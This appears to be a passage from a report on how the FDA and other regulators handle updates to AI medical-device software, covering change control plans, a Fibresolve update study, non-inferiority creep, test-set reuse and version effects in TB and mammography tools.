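The other letter, FDA's *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 727803* (12 June 2026), concerns software that monitors patients' vital signs and heart rhythms. The FDA had cleared the software in July 2022. Less than three months later, the company added a function for silencing alarms and wrote a letter to file. When assessing whether this changed a control mechanism, the company had answered "No". The FDA decided the answer should have been "Yes", because staff might miss an alarm for a life-threatening condition.

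Nihon Kohden had also begun to describe the software as "device-agnostic", meaning partly that it could take data from other companies' equipment, although the clearance covered only Nihon Kohden's own. The FDA called this a major change in intended use because the company had not validated the additional equipment and wrong readings could delay a diagnosis. An imaging company would face a similar objection if it got clearance for one make of scanner and then opened its software to all makes.

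These cases are rare in the public record. Innolitics used AI to classify 3,612 FDA warning letters and found 64 in which the agency rejected a company's decision to change an existing device without a new submission. Fourteen of the 64 involved software. In 11 of those, the company had changed code or firmware, and in the other three it had expanded its claims about what the software did. The share involving software rose from 7 of 40 letters in 2021–2024 to 7 of 24 from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend.

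The number of wrong letter-to-file decisions could be far higher than 64, because the FDA settles many disputes privately after inspections and never sees most of the files. Innolitics, which sells regulatory advice to device companies, explains both facts. The count of 64 therefore can't support its conclusion that the system works, which it bases on an estimate that companies make tens of thousands of these decisions a year.

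Innolitics found no warning letter to any company for retraining a cleared model under a letter to file. The later AI cases are about marketing. In February 2025, the FDA objected to Exer Labs' claims that its movement-analysis app could screen for Parkinson's disease and other conditions, which went beyond the app's 510(k), according to Medtech Insight's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter*. (Innolitics reports that every AI letter it found concerned a product without any clearance, so its classification may have missed this one.) In August 2025, the FDA also wrote to SeniorLife Technologies, which marketed diagnostic AI without clearance, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA enforcement against SeniorLife, Whoop signal new line in the sand*.

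The absence of a retraining case may mean that companies submit retrained models when they should, or that inspectors haven't yet read the relevant files. Nihon Kohden's alarm function was more than three years old when an inspector arrived. With a similar delay, a company that wrongly used a letter to file for a model it retrained in 2024 would not hear from the FDA until 2027 or later.

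## Changes approved in advance

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like the one for Rapid VO, a company does not have to decide for each update whether the FDA must review it. The company describes future changes and the tests each must pass in a submission, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving changes to AI software in advance. Congress gave this approach a firm legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers devices of all kinds. Under it, a company needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is "consistent with" an authorised plan.

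The FDA may clear a plan in a 510(k) if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The first condition presumably stops a company from selling a weak first version on the promise of improving it. Section 515C doesn't mention the De Novo route, so the FDA relies on its general De Novo powers there.

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so it does not include routine security patches. Plans are optional, according to FDA slides.

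### What a plan contains

Two non-binding documents describe what should go into a plan. The American one is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025 with the same three parts (FDA, 2025). It covers all three routes to market and, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), explains when a change still needs a new submission. The international one, known as N90, is *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) from the IMDRF, a forum where device regulators from different countries try to align their rules. N90 applies to all medical device software, with or without AI.

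| FDA's name | IMDRF's name | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Description of Changes | Each planned change and the reason for it |
| Modification Protocol | Change Plan | How the company will test and release each change |
| Impact Assessment | Impact Assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together |

Suppose a company sells stroke software that works with three makes of CT scanner and expects to add a fourth. In the *description of changes*, the company names the new make and states how well the software must perform on it. The FDA recommends that companies list a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, so "improve the model over time" would be too vague.

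The FDA thinks several kinds of change may be suitable:

- retraining on new data of the same kind
- accepting images from other equipment
- adding a few new inputs, such as the patient's age
- supporting a new operating system or updated cloud infrastructure
- retraining for a particular group within the patients already covered

All of them must stay within the device's intended use, so a plan can't turn a stroke tool into a tumour detector. (Products built on another company's model raise a further problem, because the device maker may not control when that model changes.)

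The *protocol* is usually the longest part, and the FDA divides it into four sections. In the first, the company explains how it will collect new scans, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how it will keep the test scans away from the people training the model. The test scans should generally come from hospitals that didn't supply the training data. In the second, the company states which parts of the software may change during retraining and what will trigger it, such as a certain number of new scans or a measured change in the data.

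The third part sets out the performance tests, with pass marks fixed in advance. The IMDRF wants these to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". The FDA also expects the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent modified version, since losses too small to fail a single update can add up. The IMDRF asks for the comparison with the original but doesn't separately ask for one with the latest version. The last part of the protocol covers installing the update, informing users and monitoring the software afterwards.

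In the *impact assessment*, the company considers what could go wrong. For instance, retraining on the fourth make of scanner might reduce the tool's accuracy on the other three, and the company has to explain how its tests would reveal this. It also considers whether a change could introduce bias against some patients, how one change might affect another, and what the combined effect of all the changes would be.

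Under a plan, the FDA authorises a method for producing later versions, but it doesn't see those versions. The company generates the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own files. If the company later makes a submission for some other change, it should summarise the changes it has made under the plan. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine whether those changes were adequate.

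A retrained stroke model that passed the tests in the plan is therefore an authorised update. If the company skipped those tests, the model has drifted from the approved version, but the hospital can't tell the difference, as with a letter to file.

### Local and automatic changes

A change can be global, giving every customer the same new version, or local, making the software differ between hospitals or even between patients. For example, the maker of a stroke tool might retrain the model separately for a hospital with unusual scanners, so different hospitals could run different authorised versions of the same product. The FDA asks companies to state in the plan which local conditions would justify such a change, and to include site-specific changes in the labelling.

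The IMDRF warns that some countries may not allow local changes, and that companies need to consider carefully how local changes interact with global ones. For example, a company might lower the alert threshold at one hospital because the model scores patients there too low. If a later global update corrects the scores, the lower threshold would then produce too many alerts.

Companies must also state whether each change is manual or automatic. A change is manual if a person has to carry out, review or approve a step, and automatic if the software makes it by itself. The FDA also calls automatic changes "continuous learning". It says it will consider plans for them, but that they add complexity, and it suggests guardrails that limit how far the software can change.

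A plan could in principle cover a model that keeps learning while in use, but the company would also have to automate the tests, and few hospitals could supply enough confirmed diagnoses to test a model that changes every day.

### Failed tests and departures from the plan

If a new version misses a pass mark, the company should record the failure and not release the change. The FDA's one exception is that the company may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a law firm's review of the guidance, notes that the draft didn't include this clarification.

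The exception is reasonable if, for example, somebody loaded damaged image files, but it could also be misused. Under a common statistical standard, a version that is just bad enough to be unacceptable has a 5% chance of passing. If the company could test it three times on fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass would be about 14%. The requirement to find an unrelated cause should prevent this, but the company does the investigation itself.

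If a company makes a planned change without following the protocol, perhaps because it couldn't collect the test data it had promised, the FDA considers a new submission likely to be necessary. If the company releases the change without one, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", as it does when a company wrongly relies on a letter to file. The ordinary rules apply to any change that isn't in the plan. The company can also choose not to make a planned change, or to submit it separately.

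### Notice to users

The FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, summarise current performance and explain how users will hear about changes. It shouldn't mention changes the company hasn't made yet. If it wrongly states that an update is in place, the device may count as misbranded.

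The unique device identifier may not alert users either, because its first part can stay the same after retraining.

Labelling gets more complicated when hospitals install updates by hand, as they do with Rapid VO. A hospital that has missed an update needs the instructions and performance figures for the older version, but the company's website may show only the new ones. The IMDRF document says that users should have labelling for the version they are using. It also suggests matching the notice to the change. A release note may be enough for a minor update, while an update that affects hospital work may need advance warning.

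### The plan's own version and the predicate rule

Each plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in its authorisation letter. Companies often revise a plan during the review. If a company can't resolve the FDA's objections to its plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan.

Changing a plan after authorisation generally requires another submission. Otherwise a company could double the accuracy loss its tests allow, then release a version that would have failed the original tests. According to the IMDRF, some countries may allow minor revisions without a new authorisation. In the United States, a company can sometimes revise a plan through a Special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to its own device. It can't use that route to add a plan for the first time, and Baumhardt reports that the FDA's electronic form rejects such submissions.

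An inspector may need two version numbers to tell whether a deployed version is authorised, one for the software and one for the plan under which the company released it. An update that satisfied version 1 of a plan might fail under a stricter version 2.

Section 515C also allows other companies to use as a predicate only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. If a competitor submits a stroke tool in 2028 with Rapid VO as its predicate, it must compare the tool with the version cleared in July 2026, even if every hospital has moved to a later one. This prevents a chain of comparisons with versions that the FDA never examined. If iSchemaView later obtains a new 510(k) for the updated software, that version can become a predicate too.

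### Fibresolve

One company, IMVARIA in California, has published its test of an update made under a plan. Its product, Fibresolve, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases. If the scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which is occasionally fatal. The FDA authorised Fibresolve and its plan through the De Novo route in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the authorised version 1 with version 2. Some of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA.

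Version 1 analyses only the CT scan, using a convolutional neural network. Version 2 adds a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and weighs how they relate to one another. This new model also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the results of the two models, but uses the version 1 model alone if any of the three clinical values is missing. Two patients scanned at the same hospital on the same day may therefore get their results from different models if staff entered a breathing test result for only one of them.

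Without a plan, IMVARIA would probably have needed a new submission, because the additions directly affect how many cases the software finds. The plan instead required version 2 to meet the original device's endpoints, which were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 also had to be *non-inferior* to version 1, meaning any loss of performance had to be smaller than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 10 percentage points.

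IMVARIA tested both versions on the 300 patients from its original study of version 1, of whom 83 had IPF. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom the software flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF whom it didn't flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| All patients flagged | 63 | 63 |

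Version 2 passed easily. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.2 points lower to 9.1 higher), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (0.5 lower to 3.7 higher). A loss of 10 points is far outside both intervals, but both include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better.

The two versions agreed on 96.7% of the 300 patients, so they disagreed on about 10. Version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, three with IPF and three without. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is right, so the update must have corrected eight of version 1's answers and made two correct ones wrong.

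The paper also reports a McNemar test with a p-value of 1.00. This test uses only the patients whose answers differ between the two versions and measures whether they split evenly into two groups. Version 2 was right for eight of these patients and version 1 for two, so comparing correctness gives a p-value of about 0.11. Five answers must have changed from no to yes and five from yes to no, because both versions flagged 63 patients, so comparing the answers themselves gives a p-value of exactly 1.00. The reported test therefore seems to compare answers rather than correctness. The results for the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the type intended for Fibresolve, fit the same explanation. Comparing correctness there would give a p-value of about 0.45, but the paper again reports 1.00.

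The reported test therefore shows only that the two versions flag similar numbers of patients. If version 2 had been wrong about all ten, with five changes in each direction, p would still have been 1.00. This problem doesn't affect the result of the non-inferiority analysis.

The margin is more worrying. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 patients with IPF. A version with a sensitivity 10 points lower would find about 26, roughly a quarter fewer. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. In the full group of patients, the lower end for sensitivity is 31.0%, 10 points below the estimate of 41.0%. A smaller original study would have had a wider interval, so this method would have allowed version 2 to be even worse. The margin should depend on how many missed diagnoses doctors and patients can accept.

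Reusing the original patients saves the company the cost of a new study, and because both versions analyse the same scans, even a modest comparison can detect small differences between them. But the scans come from patients enrolled between 2005 and 2018, and the FDA, in its guidance, asks companies to explain how they will add or substitute newer data so that tests reflect current patients. IMVARIA also knew how version 1 had performed on this group when it developed version 2. None of these patients were in the training data, but that knowledge could still have influenced design choices. The paper acknowledges that the study isn't an independent validation.

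The subgroup evidence is thin as well. The protocol required IMVARIA to confirm non-inferiority within subgroups before deployment, but the paper reports formal non-inferiority tests only for overall sensitivity and specificity, and describes its subgroup results as exploratory. Among patients whose lung function was still good, in whom the disease is hardest to see, both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases, so the new inputs brought no improvement.

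Fibresolve runs in the cloud, so IMVARIA could presumably move every hospital to version 2 at once. The paper doesn't report how many hospitals use it or how the company told them about the change.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the new option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, and the first dates from the third quarter of 2023.

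The researchers also checked which parts of the 43 plans were public. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% had a published list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four were public for 72%. The FDA receives the full plan, so an element missing from the public documents may still exist. But for about a quarter of these devices, the public record didn't show how a hospital would be told about an update.

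Of the companies whose notification plans were public, 70% intended to change the labelling or instructions for use. A third would display a message in the software, 30% would write to customers directly and 18% would publish release notes. Just over half would use at least two methods. Revised instructions are a weak form of notice on their own, since staff who have used a tool for years have little reason to read them again.

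Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives the highest, with plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 alone (16.7%). *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of only 15 AI devices with a plan up to the end of 2024. These figures can't both be right if they count the same thing. The first study searched the FDA's public summaries and may have included some that mention a plan the FDA hadn't authorised.

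Timing probably explains part of this. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024, two years into the three-year period that Dabek and colleagues studied. Half of the AI devices authorised in 2024 spent more than 162 days in review, so many of those authorised in early 2025 must have entered review before the guidance was final. If timing is the main cause, the share should rise sharply from late 2025.

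The extra work and delay are another likely reason. The IMDRF notes that a plan takes more preparation and may delay a product's launch. The company also has to design tests for changes it may never make. The IMDRF suggests that companies leave the plan out of the first submission and add it when they first submit a change, so some of the 794 devices may get plans later. Companies that follow this advice in the United States can't use the Special 510(k), the route used for 20 of the 159 AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024.

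A plan is also useful only if the company can predict what it will want to change. Freyer and colleagues point out that developers of innovative AI often can't. Other companies may not want to retrain their models. And a company that expects to justify most updates with a letter to file has little reason to accept the stricter conditions of a plan. Nobody knows how many companies reason this way, because their letters to file are not public.

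Inexperience seems a weaker explanation. The study of 2024 devices suggests that manufacturers are unsure how to use the plans, but Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained them. They conclude that "unidentified barriers" remain. Both studies relied on FDA records, which can't show why a company decided against a plan. A survey of manufacturers would be more informative.

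The FDA can also refuse a plan because of a company's record. It must deny a plan in a PMA application if the company's manufacturing or installation controls break the quality system rules. For a 510(k), it may withhold clearance if breaking those rules could seriously endanger patients. These provisions probably account for few of the missing plans, but they give companies with poor records another reason not to apply.

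### Other countries

The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published principles for these plans in 2023. Health Canada has since begun to accept such plans, under guidance it issued in February 2025. British device law had no formal provision for them when the principles came out, though the regulator intended to add one.

Japan has had its own system since 2020. The manufacturer asks the regulator to confirm a plan for future changes, then notifies it before making each one instead of applying for a new approval. The regulator therefore knows which planned changes a company is making, whereas the FDA generally has to wait for an inspection or a later submission to find out.

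According to the IMDRF document, countries differ on which software changes need review, and therefore on what a plan has to cover. A company that sells the same product in several countries may have to write several plans, or release an update in some countries before others.

The European Union's AI Act has an exemption for planned changes, but Khan and Saeed point out that it doesn't specify how detailed the description of those changes has to be. A company can't be sure whether it must list a range of permitted weights and thresholds or can merely state that it will retrain the model every year. The exemption will have little practical effect until the Act's high-risk requirements apply to medical devices in 2028.

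In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar exemption in the Medical Devices Regulation. The proposal would add change control plans to a revised Annex IX, which governs how notified bodies assess quality systems and technical documentation. The manufacturer would submit the plan with its application and could later make the agreed changes without a new assessment.

Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but expect it to solve only part of the problem. It would cover changes that a manufacturer can foresee, but not models that learn continuously without a fixed end point. It also would not cover AI agents that consult databases such as PubMed, because the agents' answers can change when the database does, even if the software stays the same. They also note that in the United States, how flexible a plan can be depends on what the regulator will accept. In Europe, many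 separate notified bodies would make that judgement, so one might reject a plan that another accepts. Freyer and colleagues therefore want official guidance on the evidence and monitoring required, and on what happens when a change falls outside the plan.

They also recommend that EUDAMED, the EU's device database, link each certificate to software versions and changes made after sale. If the EU did this, a hospital could check whether an update was part of an authorised plan, which the American databases don't currently allow.

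The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the reform, and Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. Until then, a manufacturer may be able to release a retrained model in the United States under its plan while a European notified body still has to assess the same change. Hospitals in the two markets could use different versions of one product for months, even though each version complies with its own regulator's rules.

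## How a series of small updates can lower performance

Under a change control plan, a manufacturer usually has to show that a retrained model is about as good as an earlier version. Each update can pass that test while the product gets steadily worse.

### Non-inferiority testing

An update that adds support for a new scanner doesn't have to make the software more accurate. The company can instead test for non-inferiority, as the plan for Fibresolve required. For sensitivity, any loss has to be smaller than the margin:

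new sensitivity − old sensitivity > −margin

The company can only estimate these sensitivities from a test set, so it has to allow for chance. A common method is to subtract 1.645 standard errors from the observed difference and pass the update if the result is above −margin. An update that is worse by exactly the margin then has a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and both versions of a stroke tool read scans from the same 300 stroke patients. The versions disagree on 30 patients. If the old version is right on 17 of those and the new one on 13, the observed loss is 1.3 points. The calculation gives −4.3, which is within the margin, so the update passes. If the split is 19 to 11, the observed loss is 2.7 points and the calculation gives −5.7. That update fails even though the observed loss is within the margin, because 300 patients are too few to rule out a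 loss of more than 5 points.

A margin that sounds small can allow a lot of harm. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography software with human readers, using a 5% margin. The software passed with a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first reader. The first reader's rate means 48 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and a loss of 5 points would roughly double that number.

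### Bio-creep

Now suppose the stroke tool starts with a sensitivity of 90%, each update lowers its true sensitivity by 4 percentage points, and the company compares each update with the version just before it. Every loss is within the 5-point margin. After five updates, sensitivity has fallen to 70%, and the tool misses three times as many strokes as it did at the start. If the company had compared each update with the original, it would have accepted the first, at 86%, but rejected the second, at 82%, because it fell below the 85% limit.

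Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual decline *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where researchers may compare each new drug with the last one that passed. They consider the risk greater for software because companies can change it quickly and easily. The decline can happen even when a company means well, for example if it wants a model that is cheaper to run or needs fewer inputs, or if it retrains on patients who don't represent future ones.

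The example assumes that every update passes its test, which is unlikely at this rate of loss. In a 300-patient test like the one above, an update that truly loses 4 points would pass only about 14% of the time. The test would need about 6,000 stroke patients for that update to pass 80% of the time. But an update that loses 1 point would pass the 300-patient test about 70% of the time, so creep is more plausible at this slower rate.

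### Rules for approving updates

Feng and colleagues simulated six approval policies. They defined a new version as acceptable if it was non-inferior, within a margin of 5 points, on both sensitivity and specificity and better on at least one of them.

In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse switched with each version, so both gradually fell. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 steps, then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement.

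| Policy | A new version must be acceptable compared with | Error it controls | Final sensitivity, first simulation (start 78.8%) | Final sensitivity, second simulation (start 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing; every version passes | None | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | Error in each test, but not over the series | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | Error in each test, but not over the series | 77.9% | 74.9% |
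| BAC | Every version approved so far | Expected number of bad approvals in a period | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every version approved so far | Bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | No updates, so no bad approvals | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the first simulation, sensitivity and specificity both fell by about 7 points when each update was compared only with the latest version. Comparing only with the original version prevented that fall, but in the second simulation it let the company undo much of its earlier improvement.

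The FDA asks for comparisons with both the original version and the latest one. This is better than either comparison alone, but a product can still lose its earlier improvements. If each comparison allows a drop of up to 5 points, a product that had improved from 70% to 80% could fall to 76%, then 72%, then 68%. Every update would pass both comparisons, even though the last would leave the product worse than the original.

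The BAC and BABR policies close this gap by testing a new version against every earlier approved one, oldest first, and stopping at the first failure. A "bad approval" is the approval of a version that is unacceptable compared with at least one of those earlier versions. Under BAC (bad approval count), each round of testing uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, and the company gets that part back after a set time. In the simulations, the allowance was 0.2 expected bad approvals over 15 time steps. Under BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios), the company earns extra allowance when it proves that a version is better than the previous benchmark. It earns none for alternating between two equally good versions.

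The caution of BAC and BABR also delays good updates. In a third simulation, the company retrained its model on a growing set of patients, so later versions were generally better. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 92.2% when all versions were approved, 82.5% under either BAC or BABR, and 57.4% with no updates. Even these strict policies were therefore far better than keeping the original model.

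The guarantees also depend on stable conditions. When the ranking of the simulated versions changed over time, so that a worse one sometimes looked better, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings (2020)* addresses this problem. These policies also can't control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

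Afdideh and colleagues tried a fixed comparison with the original version of their sepsis model. After they added training data from a second hospital, one version had a sensitivity of 70.2%. This was above their absolute minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original, more than the 1.5-point loss they allowed, so their system sent the version for clinical review. Its sensitivity was also 10.7 points lower than the previous version's, though its specificity was 6.9 points higher. The system then approved the next version, which had a sensitivity of 69.7%, so the fixed comparison did not stop every loss of this size.

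### Testing many versions on the same patients

New scans with confirmed diagnoses are expensive to collect, so a company may prefer to reuse its test set, as IMVARIA did for Fibresolve. But each time it does, it builds on the changes that pass rather than those that fail. After enough rounds, it has selected changes that happen to suit the patients in the test set, and the software performs better on them than it would on other patients.

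Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a series of updates to a model. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and, when one passed, made further changes in the same direction. With an ordinary test at a 10% error rate, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

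Testing each version on fresh data would stop the developer from learning the test set, but each added test would still raise the risk that a bad version passes by chance, as repeating a failed test does. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the number of tests, or a pass mark that gets stricter as the number grows.

Another remedy is to hide the test scans from the developers, which the FDA's guidance already calls for, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes. This isn't enough by itself. The simulated developer saw only "pass" or "fail" and still ended up with a worse model.

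Feng and colleagues therefore combine pass-or-fail results with stricter thresholds. The simplest correction divides the permitted error among all the versions that the company might conceivably test. The number of versions grows very fast because each one can depend on all the earlier results, and for 15 tests it reaches 2^15 − 1 = 32,767. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, this correction led to only two approved versions on average.

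The best method approved 5.5 updates and reached an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. When a test succeeds, the method passes its error allowance to later tests, and it accounts for the similarity between successive versions. The company must also specify in advance exactly how it would retrain the model if it ignored the test results. A change control plan already contains much of that description, so the method could fit the FDA's system fairly well.

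It is sometimes hard to tell whether a published comparison has this problem. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, researchers rescored 110 earlier patients with an updated ultrasound tool. The manufacturer had trained the update partly on "the Mainz data". If those data came from the same patients, the rescored results aren't an independent test. The study's 23 new patients are a safer guide. The software's classification closely matched the examiner's for 32 of their 33 nodules, but the sample is small.

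### Tuberculosis software

Some of the best evidence on real updates comes from software that looks for tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays. The software gives each X-ray a score, and the screening programme chooses the threshold above which a person needs a laboratory test. A retrained model may give the same X-ray a different score, so the old threshold may no longer select the same people for testing.

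Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of the Dutch product CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had confirmed TB. The three versions were about equally good at separating people with TB from people without it. At a threshold of 40, however, version 5 missed 20 of the 99, version 6 missed 11 and version 7 missed 33. A programme that installed version 7 and left its threshold alone would have missed three times as many people as with version 6. (The comparison may slightly favour version 5, because its scores helped decide who had a laboratory test in the first place.)

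An update can also increase false alarms. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a South Korean product on 2,708 people in Vietnam. With the old threshold, the new version missed 10 people with TB, compared with 27 for the old version, but false alarms rose from 1,315 to 1,868, and the programme would have needed 36% more laboratory tests. With a new threshold, the new version missed 27 people, the same number as the old version, and gave 1,380 false alarms, which was not significantly different from the old version's result.

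Two other studies found larger gains in accuracy. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) used 12,890 X-rays from Bangladesh. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) used 6,524 from South Africa and Lesotho.

| Study | Product and versions | AUC | Threshold needed for similar sensitivity |
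|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and colleagues | CAD4TB 5, 6, 7 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80 | 40, 47, 20 (about 80% sensitivity) |
| Qin and colleagues | CAD4TB 6, 7 | 0.82, 0.90 | 62, 50 (90%) |
| Nzimande and colleagues | CAD4TB 6, 7 | 0.83, 0.87 | 52, 21 (90%) |
| Qin and colleagues | qXR 2, 3 | 0.87, 0.91 | 61, 60 (90%) |
| Codlin and colleagues | INSIGHT CXR 3.1, 3.9 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.217, 0.480 (90%) |

The threshold for qXR hardly changed, so an update doesn't always require a new one. But users can't know whether it does without testing, because developers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets, as Fehr and colleagues report. Programmes also can't simply copy a threshold from a study. The two African studies and the Bangladeshi one found very different thresholds for CAD4TB 7. The type of X-ray machine may matter too. Nzimande and colleagues found that version 6 needed a threshold between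 51 and 54 on all five X-ray systems they examined, while version 7 needed thresholds ranging from 7 to 39. The figure of 39 comes from a system with only 17 TB patients, so the true range may be narrower.

A manufacturer's non-inferiority test could easily miss this problem. If the company tests the new version at a newly chosen threshold, the update passes, and the harm occurs only at sites that keep their old threshold.

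### Mammography software

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Transpara 1.7 with Transpara 2.1, which the FDA cleared in November 2024, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening, and another 200 were interval cancers, found after the screening round, generally within two years. The AUC for both kinds together rose from 0.908 with version 1.7 to 0.928 with version 2.1.

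Transpara gives its highest score, 10, to roughly the most suspicious tenth of examinations. The totals conceal a good deal of movement:

| | Score 10 in version 1.7 | Gained it in 2.1 | Lost it in 2.1 | Score 10 in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 642 | 58 | 11 | 689 |
| Interval cancers | 90 | 23 | 24 | 89 |

Of the 200 interval cancers, 47 moved into or out of the top category, although the totals barely changed. Overall, version 2.1 also gave 642 more examinations a score of 10. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines, so the results may differ on other machines.

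A smaller comparison found less difference. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, a trade-press summary of work by Taib and colleagues, describes a test of two versions of Lunit's mammography software on 600 cases from a British quality-assurance scheme for radiologists. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, not a significant difference. This doesn't establish non-inferiority, which requires a margin, but such schemes could give hospitals a quick check independent of the manufacturer.

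### Clinicians who know the old version's errors

An update can improve the software and still make the clinicians who use it less accurate. Suppose an old version catches 90 of 100 cancers, and the ten it misses are all of one type. The radiologists know this, check for that type themselves and find all ten. A new version catches 94, but the six it misses are of types the radiologists have learned to rely on it for, and they find only two of them. The software now catches four more cancers, but the total found by the software and radiologists together has fallen from 100 to 96.

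Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call an update *compatible* if it fits what users have learned from the earlier version. In experiments in three high-stakes fields, they found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They propose penalizing new errors during retraining, so that the developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user and reports a better trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely between users. In a hospital, two radiologists in the same department could then be using models with different weights, which would make the deployed version even harder to identify.

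The Transpara results give some idea of how compatible a real update is. Of the cancers that scored 10 in version 1.7, 98% of those found at screening kept that score in version 2.1, but only 73% of interval cancers did. In 20 of the 24 interval cancers that lost the top score, both radiologists had originally read the mammogram as negative, so these were cases where a warning might have helped most. Larsen and colleagues did not test radiologists using either version, so nobody knows how many of these cancers radiologists would have caught.

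A company's change control plan could limit the number of cases that the old version caught and the new one misses, alongside the usual limits on sensitivity and specificity. The company would have to compare the two versions patient by patient, which it can do whenever both have read the same scans. It could also tell clinicians which kinds of cases the new version handles worse, since clinicians who know only that average performance rose have no reason to change where they look.

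## Unchanged software whose performance falls, and the monitoring meant to catch it

A hospital that never installs updates avoids the risk of a bad one, but its software can still become less accurate through data drift as patients, equipment and practice change. Checking the installed files can't reveal the drop in accuracy.

### Three kinds of data drift

Let X stand for the inputs that a model receives, such as the pixels of a scan, and Y for whether the patient has the disease. P(Y | X) is then the probability of disease given a particular input. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of drift by which probability changes:

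- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital switches to thinner CT slices. A given image still means the same chance of a blocked artery, but the model now sees more images of a kind it may handle less well. Rapid VO's test results suggested such a weakness with very thin slices.
- **Prevalence shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. The disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same on scans as before.
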